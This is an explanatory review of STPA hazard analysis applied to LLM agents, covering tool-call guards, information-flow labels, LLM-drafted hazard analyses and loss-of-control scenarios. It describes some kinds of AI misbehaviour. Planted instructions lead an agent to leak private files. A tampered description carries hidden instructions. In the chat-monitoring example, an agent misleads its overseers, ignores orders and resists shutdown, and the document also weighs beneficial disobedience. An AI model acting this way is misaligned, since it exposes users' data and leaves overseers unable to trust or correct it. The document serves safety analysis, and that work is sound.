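An agent is a language model that can call tools, which are programs that fetch data or act on the world. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to other software, and users often combine tools from several suppliers. Whether a tool for searching emails is safe depends on what else the agent can access and do, as the standard's maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. If an agent can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send messages out, a stranger can write text that tricks it into leaking the data.

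*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on the code-hosting platform GitHub in which instructions planted by an attacker led an agent to read private files and publish their contents. Each tool the agent used worked as its makers intended. An analysis of two tools can therefore go out of date when a user adds a third, even though the first two haven't changed.

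Automating STPA produces a longer list of requirements, which is too long to manage. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), Hong, She and colleagues used a language model to carry out STPA on an assistant for medical records and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They reduced these to 38 by drawing a random 4%, merging similar ones, sampling again, splitting up the compound ones and removing duplicates.

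Both proposals avoid the problem by putting constraints outside the model. A validator can check every answer before the user receives it, and a program between the agent and its tools can check every call before it runs. The model can still write anything, but it can act only through its tools, which may be few.

This works best for agents with a narrow purpose, and Doshi and colleagues deliberately limit their proposal to such agents. Hong, She and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of agents. Five of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a fixed domain included general rules precise enough to check, while none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did.

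### From a leaked appointment to a rule

Doshi and colleagues give the example of an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using three tools, which list calendar events, update an event and send an email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then notifies the user's colleagues by email and reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved, and the user approved the new time but not the wording of the email.

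To anticipate such a leak, the developers list the stakeholders and what each one values, then define the loss that would violate each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. The other attendees value timely communication, so another loss is late notice of a change. The developers then ask what the agent could do to cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements.

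A program can't check a requirement that contains words like "private" or "promptly". Doshi and colleagues therefore turn each requirement into a rule about data and tool calls:

| Requirement | Checkable rule |
|---|---|
| Notification emails contain only essential details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | An event's details are private to people who are not attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private. Each email must exclude whatever is private to its recipient |
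| The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change | Each update to an event is directly followed by one email to every attendee |

Under the privacy rule, the agent may not tell Bob anything about the appointment, whatever its title, because he is not attending it. A filter that looks for sensitive content would have to recognise that the title is sensitive, and it may fail.

A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and enforce the rules in one of four ways:

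- Block it, if private data would go into an email.
- Require it, such as the email to each attendee after an update.
- Allow it without asking, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- Ask the user, for instance whether an email should include something private.

Doshi and colleagues want to keep questions to the user rare, because people who receive too many requests for approval get used to them.

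In the example, the agent chose 3 pm because of the appointment, so the meeting's new time derives from private information. Taken literally, the privacy rule forbids the agent from telling Bob when the meeting is. The user can authorise the disclosure, but the agent would then have to ask after almost every change.

Doshi and colleagues also mention a more conservative policy that blocks all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. This policy conflicts with the notification rule, because the agent has to list the events to find the clash and must then send an email. Doshi and colleagues suggest more flexible options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email or using approved templates. A template containing only the meeting's title and new time would resolve both problems, provided the developers decided in advance that attendees may always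 know the new time.

Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent could move an important meeting or delete a critical event, but the two requirements don't address this danger either. An agent could follow both and still move a meeting to a time when nobody can come, as long as it emailed everyone. Their version of STPA goes from losses to behaviours to requirements without a control structure or a table of UCAs. Applying the four types of UCA to "update event" would probably have revealed the gap. They offered the requirements only as examples, but a developer who follows the shortened procedure could easily make the same omission.

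### What Doshi and colleagues built

They modelled the agent, its tools and its messages in Alloy, a formal language with an analyser that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a certain length. They did not build the program that would intercept tool calls. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules and the required confirmations, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

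The Alloy result is good evidence that the rules are consistent and strict enough within the model. However, every message in the model already carries confidentiality and integrity labels. A real system has to obtain those labels, and the Alloy result doesn't show that they would be right. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a related criticism of STAMP analyses in general, that they are valid only within the frame the analyst draws and that a more detailed frame makes it more tempting to mistake a passed analysis for a safe system.

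Doshi and colleagues propose that the Model Context Protocol should require each supplier to label what its tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. In March 2026, the protocol had only four optional yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour, such as whether it can destroy data. The protocol's maintainers said that software should not rely on these hints unless they come from a trusted supplier, since a tool described as read-only could still delete files. A proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was then a draft, and in late November the list of accepted and final proposals on the protocol's website still included no such labels.

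False labels would give the guard a wrong process model, so it would enforce a correct rule using false information. A company that writes all its own tools can largely avoid this problem, but one that lets employees add tools from the internet can't.

### Simpler rules on working agents

Hong, She and colleagues tested guards on working agents in three simulated settings: airline customer service, a car's voice assistant, and a medical records assistant. The policy for the medical assistant combined 38 requirements from STPA with 50 that a language model had written directly. The three policies contained 126 requirements that an agent could violate, and the researchers judged that a program could enforce 93 of them (74%).

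Simple checks, such as confirming that a flight has not already departed before cancelling it, were enough for 88 of the 93. The other five needed rules about information flow or the order of calls, both of which appear in the calendar example. Developers may therefore be able to prevent many violations without solving the labelling problem. However, the airline and car policies came from existing benchmarks, which may contain fewer hazards like the calendar leak than real workplaces do.

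The researchers then ran the agents with and without the guards, using models from 2024 and 2025:

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no guards | Task success, no guards | Task success, with guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guards reject exactly the calls that the researchers counted as violations, so there were necessarily no violations with the guards on. The guards also did not reduce task success, which is a more informative result. The improvements for the car and medical assistants were statistically significant, but those for the airline agent could be due to chance.

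Hong, She and colleagues suggest that the guards help because they explain each refusal, which lets the agent try something else. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested this more directly with five Qwen models on the same family of customer service tasks. Their guard also stopped every forbidden call. Four of the five models completed more tasks when the guard told the agent which rule a call had broken than when it only refused the call. Designers should therefore specify a guard's feedback to the agent as carefully as its rules.

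A guard also depends on the accuracy of the information it checks. Before a ticket is cancelled, one of the airline guards compares the ticket's owner with a user ID, but the agent supplies that ID. If the agent copied the owner's ID from the ticket, the check would pass no matter who had asked for the cancellation, unless another check tied the ID to the logged-in user. An analyst would find this by asking where the guard's process model gets its data.

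### Useful actions that the rules block

Information-flow rules are harder to enforce on a language model than on ordinary software. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, traditional systems can label individual variables or files, but a language model processes its input as one stream of tokens that may mix many sources. Once the model has read a confidential document, anything it writes could derive from that document, so a cautious guard has to treat all its later output as confidential.

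Labels therefore spread until they block harmless work, a problem called label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents that shared tasks of 20 tool calls. They measured the fraction of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it.

Spreading the tools over more agents reduced this fraction, because each agent was exposed to less. But if every agent can communicate directly with every other, there are 10 channels to monitor with 5 agents and 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, but no arrangement removed the problem. The simulation counted labelled calls, not failed tasks, so the practical effect depends on how many of those calls a company's rules would block.

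Another option is to estimate which inputs influenced each output and drop the other labels. *Sightline* (2026) did this for an agent based on a small Qwen model. It removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed real flows in 3.9% of episodes. That may be a good trade-off for a shopping assistant, but for medical records it gives up the guarantee that the strict rules were meant to provide.

### Harm in the answer itself

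Some of the most likely harms involve no tool call. In a case that Hong, She and colleagues cite, Air Canada had to pay a customer who was harmed by believing a misleading answer from its chatbot.

In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) used STPA to plan tests for the US Department of Defense. They considered applications in which a language model answers questions from a collection of documents. Even experts found it very difficult to list the hazards from scratch, so Charnetzki and Pomales reduced the hazards to six general scenarios that each project can adapt. In one scenario, nobody notices that an answer is poor, and in another, the user relies on the system too much or too little.

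Charnetzki and Pomales rated six scenarios for a fictional business analysis tool. Only the one in which a user doesn't notice a poor answer received high ratings for both technical risk and impact. A rule about tools wouldn't prevent this, because the application could retrieve only documents that the analyst is allowed to read and still summarise them wrongly, leading a manager to a bad decision. Charnetzki and Pomales therefore recommend tests with users to find out whether they notice bad answers and can correct them.

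The validator in the trail recommender can only check claims for which it has data, such as whether a trail is open. Hong, She and colleagues concluded that a program probably couldn't enforce 33 of their 126 requirements. These included using the right tone, not making things up, and following rules that depend on common sense. A second language model could judge these, but it would make mistakes too.

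Developers can sometimes rewrite a requirement so that a program can enforce it. Under the airline's policy, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which leaves the model to decide what counts as asking. Hong, She and colleagues suggest that a guard could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This would stop unprompted offers, but a customer who wrote "I want my money back" would get nothing, even with a valid claim. An airline that used such a rule would need to find out how often this happens. The guard's record of blocked calls would not include these cases if the agent had learned not to attempt the calls.

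## A language model that performs hazard analysis

A language model carried out the STPA that produced the 5,138 candidate requirements for the medical records assistant. Analysts want this help because even a small system with 20 control actions may need 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios, as Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* also recommends language models for exploring losses and hazards, but warns against leaving the whole analysis to them.

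### How good the drafts are

Early results were poor. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) uploaded the STPA handbook to ChatGPT and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The first answers included "Thermal Control System Malfunction", which is a component failure, not a state of the whole satellite. Getting two hazards took two hours and 22 prompts. Thomas says a person usually takes 10 to 20 minutes, plus half an hour to learn the method. The prompts were deliberately simple, so better ones might have helped.

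Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brake controls, lists of losses and hazards, and some worked examples. The model wrote 50 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA marked 39 of the UCAs (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) as correct and useful.

The second figure is hard to believe. The input also included hazards that the handbook uses for other systems, and the model based 22 of its 50 scenarios on those. One was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which is irrelevant to aircraft brakes, yet the annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful. A loss scenario doesn't have to involve a UCA, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues reply, but it does have to concern the system under analysis. If most of the 22 are irrelevant, the real success rate is closer to half.

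*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a similar figure from a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues, in which experts had to correct about half of the UCAs that ChatGPT wrote with GPT-4.

These percentages measure how much of the output is right, not how much of the danger it covers. A model that found 40 of a system's 100 real UCAs and wrote nothing else would score 100%. To measure completeness, researchers need an expert analysis to compare with, and few have made that comparison:

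- Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for STPA of an emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They found it inadequate without human intervention. With careful design it could outperform experts, but its results tended to be less comprehensive.
- *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested four models on a related method, the hazard and operability study, in which analysts look for deviations from the intended operation of a plant. Only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid, and the safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures.

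*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to build on their own earlier answers when they carried out STPA alone. This matters because each STPA step depends on the one before.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old, and current models would probably get a higher share of their entries right. But that share doesn't measure what a model leaves out.

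### The tool as a system to analyse

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built a tool that drafts an STPA and then applied STPA to the tool, a method they call meta-STPA. They write that earlier researchers had analysed every system except the tool itself, but this overlooks at least two precedents. Thomas had already drawn a control structure with a human facilitator above ChatGPT, and Zafar, Carella and Mata, in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025), had used STPA to find risks in how such tools behave and how engineers use them. Tetteh and colleagues add a set of constraints that they link to specific parts of the tool's code.

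An engineer gives the tool a description of a system, and a language model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. An ordinary program then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type. The model must fill each slot with a UCA or a reason why none applies, and then write a safety constraint for each UCA. Eight validators, programs that mostly match patterns in the text, check for faults such as vague wording and unknown safety standards. If several models have analysed the same system, a voting program compares their results. An export gate blocks the PDF and email versions of the report while any error remains, unless the engineer overrides it with a written justification.

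In the meta-STPA, the controllers are the language model, the validators, the voting program, the export gate and the engineer. Two of the listed control actions, flagging errors and reporting disagreement between models, would normally count as feedback, because they inform a decision that the gate or the engineer makes.

The table applies the four types to two other control actions. Tetteh and colleagues mention the tampered description and the release with unresolved errors, and their rules imply that the validators must run before export. The remaining entries are illustrations.

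| Type of UCA | The model generates UCAs | The export gate releases the report |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command leads to a hazard | The model generates no UCA for a command that is dangerous in some context | The gate withholds a report when designers need its warnings before they settle the design |
| Giving the command leads to a hazard | The model generates UCAs from a tampered description that contains instructions to play down a hazard | The gate releases a report while validation errors are unresolved |
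| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The model generates UCAs before the engineer has added a controller missing from the control structure | The gate releases a report before the validators have run |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The model's answer breaks off before the UCA is complete | Not applicable, because a release is a single event |

Answers do get cut off in practice. When Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with DeepSeek-V3, eight slots received unusable answers, and the tool marked them "not applicable" and logged this. A reader who doesn't check the log could take "not applicable" to mean that the command is safe.

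From the meta-STPA, Tetteh and colleagues derived eight constraints:

| Danger | Constraint on the tool |
|---|---|
| A call to the model leaves no trace | Log every call |
| Nobody can reproduce an analysis | Record the inputs and settings of every run |
| The model changes between runs without anyone noticing | Record the exact model and version |
| Logs keep confidential material | Store only hashes of prompts and answers by default |
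| The tool's written rules change without a record | Record a hash of the rules |
| Voting misses that two findings mean the same thing | Compare findings by meaning |
| A failed analysis goes out as if it had passed | Block export until the validators have run and no errors remain |
| A tampered description steers the analysis | Treat the description as data and report any instructions in it |

Two of these constraints conflict. The log is supposed to let an investigator reconstruct what the model received and answered, but by default it contains only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the texts. A hash can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the text from it. An investigator who wants to know why a hazard is missing would need copies of the prompts from somewhere else.

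The tool also falls short of its own constraint on voting. It treats two findings a and b as the same if they share enough words:

|T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)| > 0.4

T(a) is the set of words in a, excluding common ones such as "the". "Brakes too late for a pedestrian" and "delayed deceleration when someone crosses" share no significant words, so they count as a disagreement. The models' lists of UCAs matched 22% of the time by this measure, and 75% of the time when a second program compared their meanings. An engineer who relies on the standard report would see far more disagreement than there is.

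The export gate is also easy to bypass, because the tool always writes a plain-text version for the engineer to correct, and anyone can email that file. A report that passes the gate can still be wrong, because the validators check only its form. They reject "the brakes respond in a timely manner" but accept "the brakes respond within 900 milliseconds", even if the car needs them to respond within 200.

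None of the eight constraints addresses an engineer who approves an incomplete analysis. Tetteh and colleagues leave this to a separate set of 21 rules in the model's prompt, some of which tell it to ask the engineer what is missing. Thomas's much simpler diagram includes a UCA in which the facilitator accepts incorrect or incomplete results. One possible cause is that there is so much output that the facilitator has to rely on quick checks.

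### What the evaluation measured

The 21 rules cover the content of the analysis, such as forbidding invented standards and requiring all four UCA types. Tetteh and colleagues tested the rules with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as made-up citations or overconfident verdicts. They scored each answer from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (safe).

| Rules in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
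| None | 1.03 |
| General principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models | 1.05 |
| The 21 rules | 1.85 |

The improvement is large and statistically significant. It shows that a model follows specific instructions better than general ones. Adding the eight constraints to the prompt made no significant difference. Tetteh and colleagues expected this because the constraints mostly govern the software around the model.

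Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design, and searched the results for keywords associated with each of the eight constraints. The analyses by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched all eight, and those by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini matched three. They conclude that a capable model can derive the constraints from the design alone. However, the prompt already contained the constraints and, for most of them, specified which UCA to write, so the Claude models may simply have followed instructions.

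The runs without any rules in the prompt are better evidence. In those runs, the two GPT-4o models still matched an average of 4.7 of the eight dangers, compared with 3.0 when they had all the rules. Some of these dangers are evidently easy to find in the design of such a tool. But keywords are a crude measure, since Claude Sonnet 4 matched an average of 3.7 even when it analysed an infusion pump.

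Tetteh and colleagues report that an earlier result, in which stronger rules led to more matches, disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings. They also say that no safety engineers have scored the tool's analyses. The study used a more recent model than the earlier studies did, but without such scores it can't show whether that model's STPA is as complete as an expert's.

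### Whether a draft narrows the search

The best argument for automating STPA is that it consists of many small questions in a fixed form, so a program can send each one to a language model and check that an answer came back. Raeisdanaei and colleagues think this makes STPA better suited to language models than older methods. Diemert and Weber chose STPA partly for this reason when they tested ChatGPT on the hazard analysis of a water heater in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023).

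People also skip steps. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited a government-funded project in which talented engineers had spent several years applying STPA to an information system. They used SAE J3307, an STPA standard published in March 2025, after the project had begun. The project scored zero on 57 of the 70 items, meaning the team had not addressed them at all. The team had no formal training in STPA and no experienced facilitator. A program that requires an output from every step would have prevented at least some of these gaps.

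The tool can only require analysis of control actions that are in the control structure, and the language model helps decide which ones those are. Tetteh and colleagues call their tool's analysis complete "by construction" because every control action gets four slots. For the same three devices, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 slots per device and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183, or about 11 and 46 control actions. Both analyses count as complete, but the longer one may include dangers that the shorter one misses, or it may only divide the same commands more finely.

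Siddique's worry is that the person who reviews such a draft will not notice what is missing. The draft suggests which kinds of hazard to think about. Reviewers spend most of their time checking the entries in front of them, and they doubt a hazard of their own if the model didn't list it. Meanwhile, managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule. Siddique expresses the result as a formula, which for one reviewer comes to

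Q = q + (1 − q)r

where Q is the share of all safety issues that the final analysis contains, q is the share the model finds, and r is the share of the model's omissions that the reviewer finds. Siddique supposes that a person working alone finds 85% of the issues and the model finds 65%. The four effects multiply to reduce r from 85% to under 9%, so the model and the reviewer together find only 68%.

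| Way of working | Share of issues found |
|---|---|
| One person works alone | 85% |
| The model writes a draft and one person reviews it | 68% |
| The model only does formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Three people and the model work separately, then combine their results | 88% |
| One person does the analysis, then the model looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these numbers as plausible illustrations and did not measure them, so the table shows only what the theory implies. The largest drop comes from the assumption that reviewers who spend 30% of their time searching find only 30% as much. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since people tend to find the most obvious omissions first.

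The formula is still useful because it identifies what to measure, which is the share of the model's omissions that a reviewer finds. With Siddique's figures for the model and the person, a reviewed draft matches a person working alone only if that share is at least 57%. Researchers could measure it by giving analysts a draft with known omissions and counting how many they find. Siddique calls for controlled studies but cites none on hazard analysis. The closest evidence cited is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

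Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to keep the model away from the steps where an omission does the most damage. In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' workflow, people write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure, and the model drafts only the UCAs and loss scenarios. In Tetteh and colleagues' tool, the model also proposes the hazards and control structure. In one mode, the engineer can correct each step before the next one begins, but only after seeing the model's version.

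## AI agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a table of prompts for writing loss scenarios, the step of STPA with the least guidance. Each row describes one way people could lose control of a system that contains AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues tried the table on a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent looks for bomb plots in chat messages.

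### What it means to lose control

The term "loss of control" appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but policymakers lack a shared understanding of it, according to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*. The EU code refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Other researchers mean a gradual process in which society comes to depend on AI.

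Barrett and colleagues base their definition of loss of control on STAMP. A controller has to keep a system within its safety constraints, so people have lost control whenever the system operates outside them. This definition covers both train doors that open in a tunnel and an AI system that nobody can shut down. An engineer can check for loss of control without knowing what the AI is trying to do, provided someone has written down the constraints.

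The definition treats a failure that staff correct within a minute the same as one they can never correct. An analyst who cares about the difference can add a hazard such as "the system keeps operating after the controller has ordered it to stop". The analyst also has to decide whether loss of control is a hazard or a loss. It is a hazard if it matters only because it can lead to a loss, such as deaths. Barrett and colleagues cite Francesca Gomez's view that it is a psychological harm in itself, which would make it a loss.

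### One controller and one system

The table covers the simplest control structure Barrett and colleagues could draw. A human controller, such as the staff of an AI service provider, oversees a controlled process that contains AI. Actuators carry out the controller's commands, which include changing the AI's instructions, replacing the model, adding safeguards and shutting the system down. Sensors return information about how the system and the AI behave.

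| Element | What can go wrong | Properties of AI that contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | Nobody has set a constraint, or it is out of date; the controller depends on the system too much to shut it down; the controller relaxes a constraint after a lucky period without accidents; the controller decides too slowly | AI develops faster than regulation, is valuable, and can work faster and know more than the controller |
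| Process model | The controller misjudges the AI's abilities or goals, or does not notice that the AI or its surroundings have changed | Misalignment, deception, new abilities, updates |
| Controlled process | The AI does not follow a command, or follows only some commands | Goals of its own, awareness of its situation |
| Actuators and sensors | Commands or feedback arrive late, incomplete, distorted or not at all | Behaviour that is hard to interpret, autonomy |

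The table's entries on the process model suggest what to record as a cause when a learned component has no written rule to blame. Suppose the agency wants an agent that finds bomb plots, but the developers reward it for agreeing with past flags by human analysts. The two goals give the same results on old chats but different results when plotters change their vocabulary. Barrett and colleagues would record that the controller wrongly believed the agent had learned the intended goal. This is a proper STPA cause, and it leads to a requirement for tests that distinguish the two goals. It does not explain why the developers chose that reward, because the table covers only systems in operation.

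A controller may underestimate the AI's abilities and put it behind safeguards built for a weaker system, or overestimate them and rely on it for work it cannot do.

Barrett and colleagues expect UCAs that involve timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent, because AI can act much faster than its controller. If an agent processes r chats a day, and staff take t₁ days to notice a fault, t₂ to decide what to do and t₃ to install the correction, the number of chats it processes with the fault is

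N = r(t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

At 40,000 chats a day, with delays of seven, two and one days adding up to ten, N is 400,000. Doubling the agent's speed doubles N unless the staff also get faster. A controller who cannot react in time has to predict what the system will do, and Barrett and colleagues expect such predictions to be poor for a complex AI system.

### Reading the table in both directions

An engineer who is responsible for a particular system starts with a hazard and looks for its causes. A policymaker is more likely to start with a property of AI and ask what harm it could lead to. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose two versions of the table with the columns in opposite orders. Their example row contains these entries:

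| Engineer's order | Entry | Policymaker's order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system does not meet safety constraint X | 6 |
| 2 | The relevant control action is to shut down the AI or let it continue | 5 |
| 3 | The controller does not give the shutdown command, or lets the AI run for too long | 4 |
| 4 | The controller's process model is wrong | 3 |
| 5 | The AI has different goals from those the controller assumes, and follows commands only when they do not interfere with its goals | 2 |
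| 6 | The training objective did not match the intended goal; the AI acts independently and is aware of its situation | 1 |

Starting from the hazard keeps the analysis manageable because the engineer considers only causes that could lead to it. The policymaker's order could show that one property contributes to many hazards, so that a single rule might reduce them all. But Barrett and colleagues published only one row in that order. In their full table, the hazard is only a placeholder, "safety constraint X", so a policymaker who looks up deception learns that it can break a constraint but not which one. To set priorities, the policymaker would need completed tables from many real systems. Barrett and colleagues suggest that users of such tables could develop and share them.

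The example row also combines two scenarios. In one, the controller never orders a shutdown because the AI seems to be working properly. In the other, the controller orders a shutdown and the AI does not comply. STPA treats only the first as a UCA, because in the second the controller gave the right command. Better feedback would help with the first, but the second requires a way to shut down the system without the AI's cooperation. An engineer working from the row as written might provide only one of these remedies.

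### From a bomb to the unsafe control actions

In the demonstration, the agency has legal access to the chat groups of people it suspects of planning terrorism. The AI agent reads their conversations and can also consult the internet, news and other intelligence. When it detects a bomb plot, it alerts a human intelligence officer. It records everything else so that staff can check samples.

The controllers are the staff who oversee the agent. Their feedback comes from samples of flagged and unflagged chats and from other sources' reports of bomb threats. They can update the agent, change which terms it should flag, or add another check before anyone acts on a flag. The officer who receives the alerts is part of the controlled process.

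Barrett and colleagues list one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an unidentified bombing threat. In one scenario, they also count the effect of false alarms on people as a loss, but the listed hazard does not lead to it. An analyst could add this loss to the list and a hazard such as "the agency treats an innocent conversation as a bomb plot". Without these additions, flagging more conversations seems dangerous only if the extra flags overwhelm the officers.

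They give one UCA for each of the four types. The last column below shows how an analyst could make the context more specific.

| Type of UCA | Barrett and colleagues' UCA | Possible rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command leads to a hazard | The controller does not modify an inadequate agent or take it out of operation | The controller does not update the agent when it is missing threats that contain a new code word |
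| Giving the command leads to a hazard | The controller updates the agent unnecessarily, which may cause errors elsewhere | The controller installs an update when nobody has tested it on other kinds of threat |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller acts too late on an inadequate agent | The controller updates the agent more than a set number of hours after learning of a missed threat |
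| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The controller believes a suspended agent is safe and reinstates it | The controller ends the agent's suspension while it still misses threats |

The last UCA originally described the controller's belief instead of the agent's actual state, but a controller can also reinstate a faulty agent for other reasons, such as pressure from a superior.

The list also omits the dangerous command of taking the agent out of operation when nobody else is reading the chats. Every threat in them would then go unidentified, which is the hazard the agency wants to avoid, so shutting down this system is not automatically safe. The table's entry on dependence describes staff who hesitate to shut down a system they rely on, but here they may be right to hesitate. The agency would need enough trained people to take over before it could safely suspend the agent.

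### From the unsafe control actions to the loss scenarios

Barrett and colleagues go through the elements of the control structure one at a time. Their scenarios also fit the four classes that Thomas (2024) proposed in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* to make this step more systematic. The classes are problems with decisions, feedback, the delivery of commands, and the response to commands.

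| Question | Loss scenario at the agency |
|---|---|
| Why would the controller act unsafely on correct feedback? | Staff miscalculate the agent's error rate and leave it unchanged |
| Why would the feedback be inadequate? | The agent gives misleading information, so the samples look better than its real performance |
| Why would a correct command not arrive properly? | Testing and approval delay an update while plotters use new code words |
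| Why would the system respond wrongly to a command it receives? | The agent's training makes it put privacy above flagging, so it does not flag chats in which a flag would identify someone |

The first and third scenarios could happen with any chat filter. The other two are more specific to AI agents, and an analyst used to ordinary software might well have missed them without the table.

Feedback could also be inadequate when the agent is honest, because random sampling is a poor way to find rare mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent leaves a million chats unflagged and ten of them contain a bomb threat. Staff who check 1,000 at random have about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten. To have a 95% chance, they would need to check about 260,000. Reports from other sources might reveal a missed threat sooner, but they might come only after an explosion. The agency could add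 invented bomb plots to the stream and count how many the agent flags. This would give a useful estimate of how often the agent misses threats if it treated the invented plots like real ones.

In another scenario, the system is safer when the agent disobeys. The controller orders the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain term. The agent learns that this would produce more false alarms than the officers can handle, so it ignores the order. The staff notice and force it to comply, which makes them more likely to miss a real threat. The *STPA Handbook* points out that designers may not want every command obeyed.

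However, the staff would see the same unflagged chats if the agent ignored the order for a bad reason. One remedy is to give the agent a channel for objecting and require a person to decide what happens next. Airline pilots can similarly tell air traffic control that they cannot follow an instruction. The agency would still have to check the agent's explanation against other evidence.

Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to apply and many of its rows relevant. This is weak evidence, because they wrote both the table and the example and did not compare their analysis with one by someone without the table. They also say they did not compare their framework with others, and that no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems.

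A set of prompts can also encourage analysts to stop too early. According to the *STPA Handbook*, the most common mistake in this step is listing single factors instead of scenarios, which makes analysts overlook how factors combine. Some rows of the table give "human error" as the underlying factor. An analyst who copied that into a report would be stopping at the point where, in STPA, they should ask why the error seemed reasonable.

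### What the framework excludes

The simplest structure has no managers or regulators above the controller, although some rows list missing regulation as a cause. If the agency's staff cannot decide how many missed threats are acceptable, the analysis does not show who should have decided for them. Barrett and colleagues also exclude malicious people.

Three further exclusions concern AI itself:

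- **Multiple interacting agents.** Agents in one system or in several could collude or affect one another in ways that nobody intended.
- **Systems that modify themselves.** An AI system might change its own architecture or training process.
- **AI controllers.** An AI system might take the controller's place or help a person to make the controller's decisions.

The agency example goes partly beyond these limits. In one scenario, the agent develops a new goal of learning from the internet and from agents in other systems. The scenario describes the resulting danger for the agency, but the control structure does not include the other agents, so an analyst could not say who controls them or who should limit the exchange. For a more detailed control structure, Barrett and colleagues refer to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which analyses a coding agent used in research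 and development.

### A chief executive and a superintelligence

Barrett and colleagues support their choice of STPA with an analogy to large organisations. A chief executive is less capable than an organisation of thousands of people but controls it through layers of management, and analysts have applied STPA to such organisations. People also resemble AI systems in that both learn rather than follow a written design, are hard to see inside, and can deceive those who oversee them.

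The analogy supports the claim that STPA can describe a weaker controller above a stronger process, but it doesn't show that the control will work. STPA lists ways control can fail, and companies with capable executives still have serious accidents. An executive also has advantages that a person in charge of a very capable AI system might lack. According to the *STPA Handbook*, controllers typically have better information or capability for judging what they supervise. An executive may know less chemistry than the company's chemists, but can ask a second chemist to check the first one's work.

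Barrett and colleagues admit that AI may differ from people in its speed, how strongly it optimises for a goal, and how widely it can deceive. They also say that controlling a superintelligent AI is a different challenge from controlling an organisation. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that human organisations are limited by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a wholly non-human corporation would not be.

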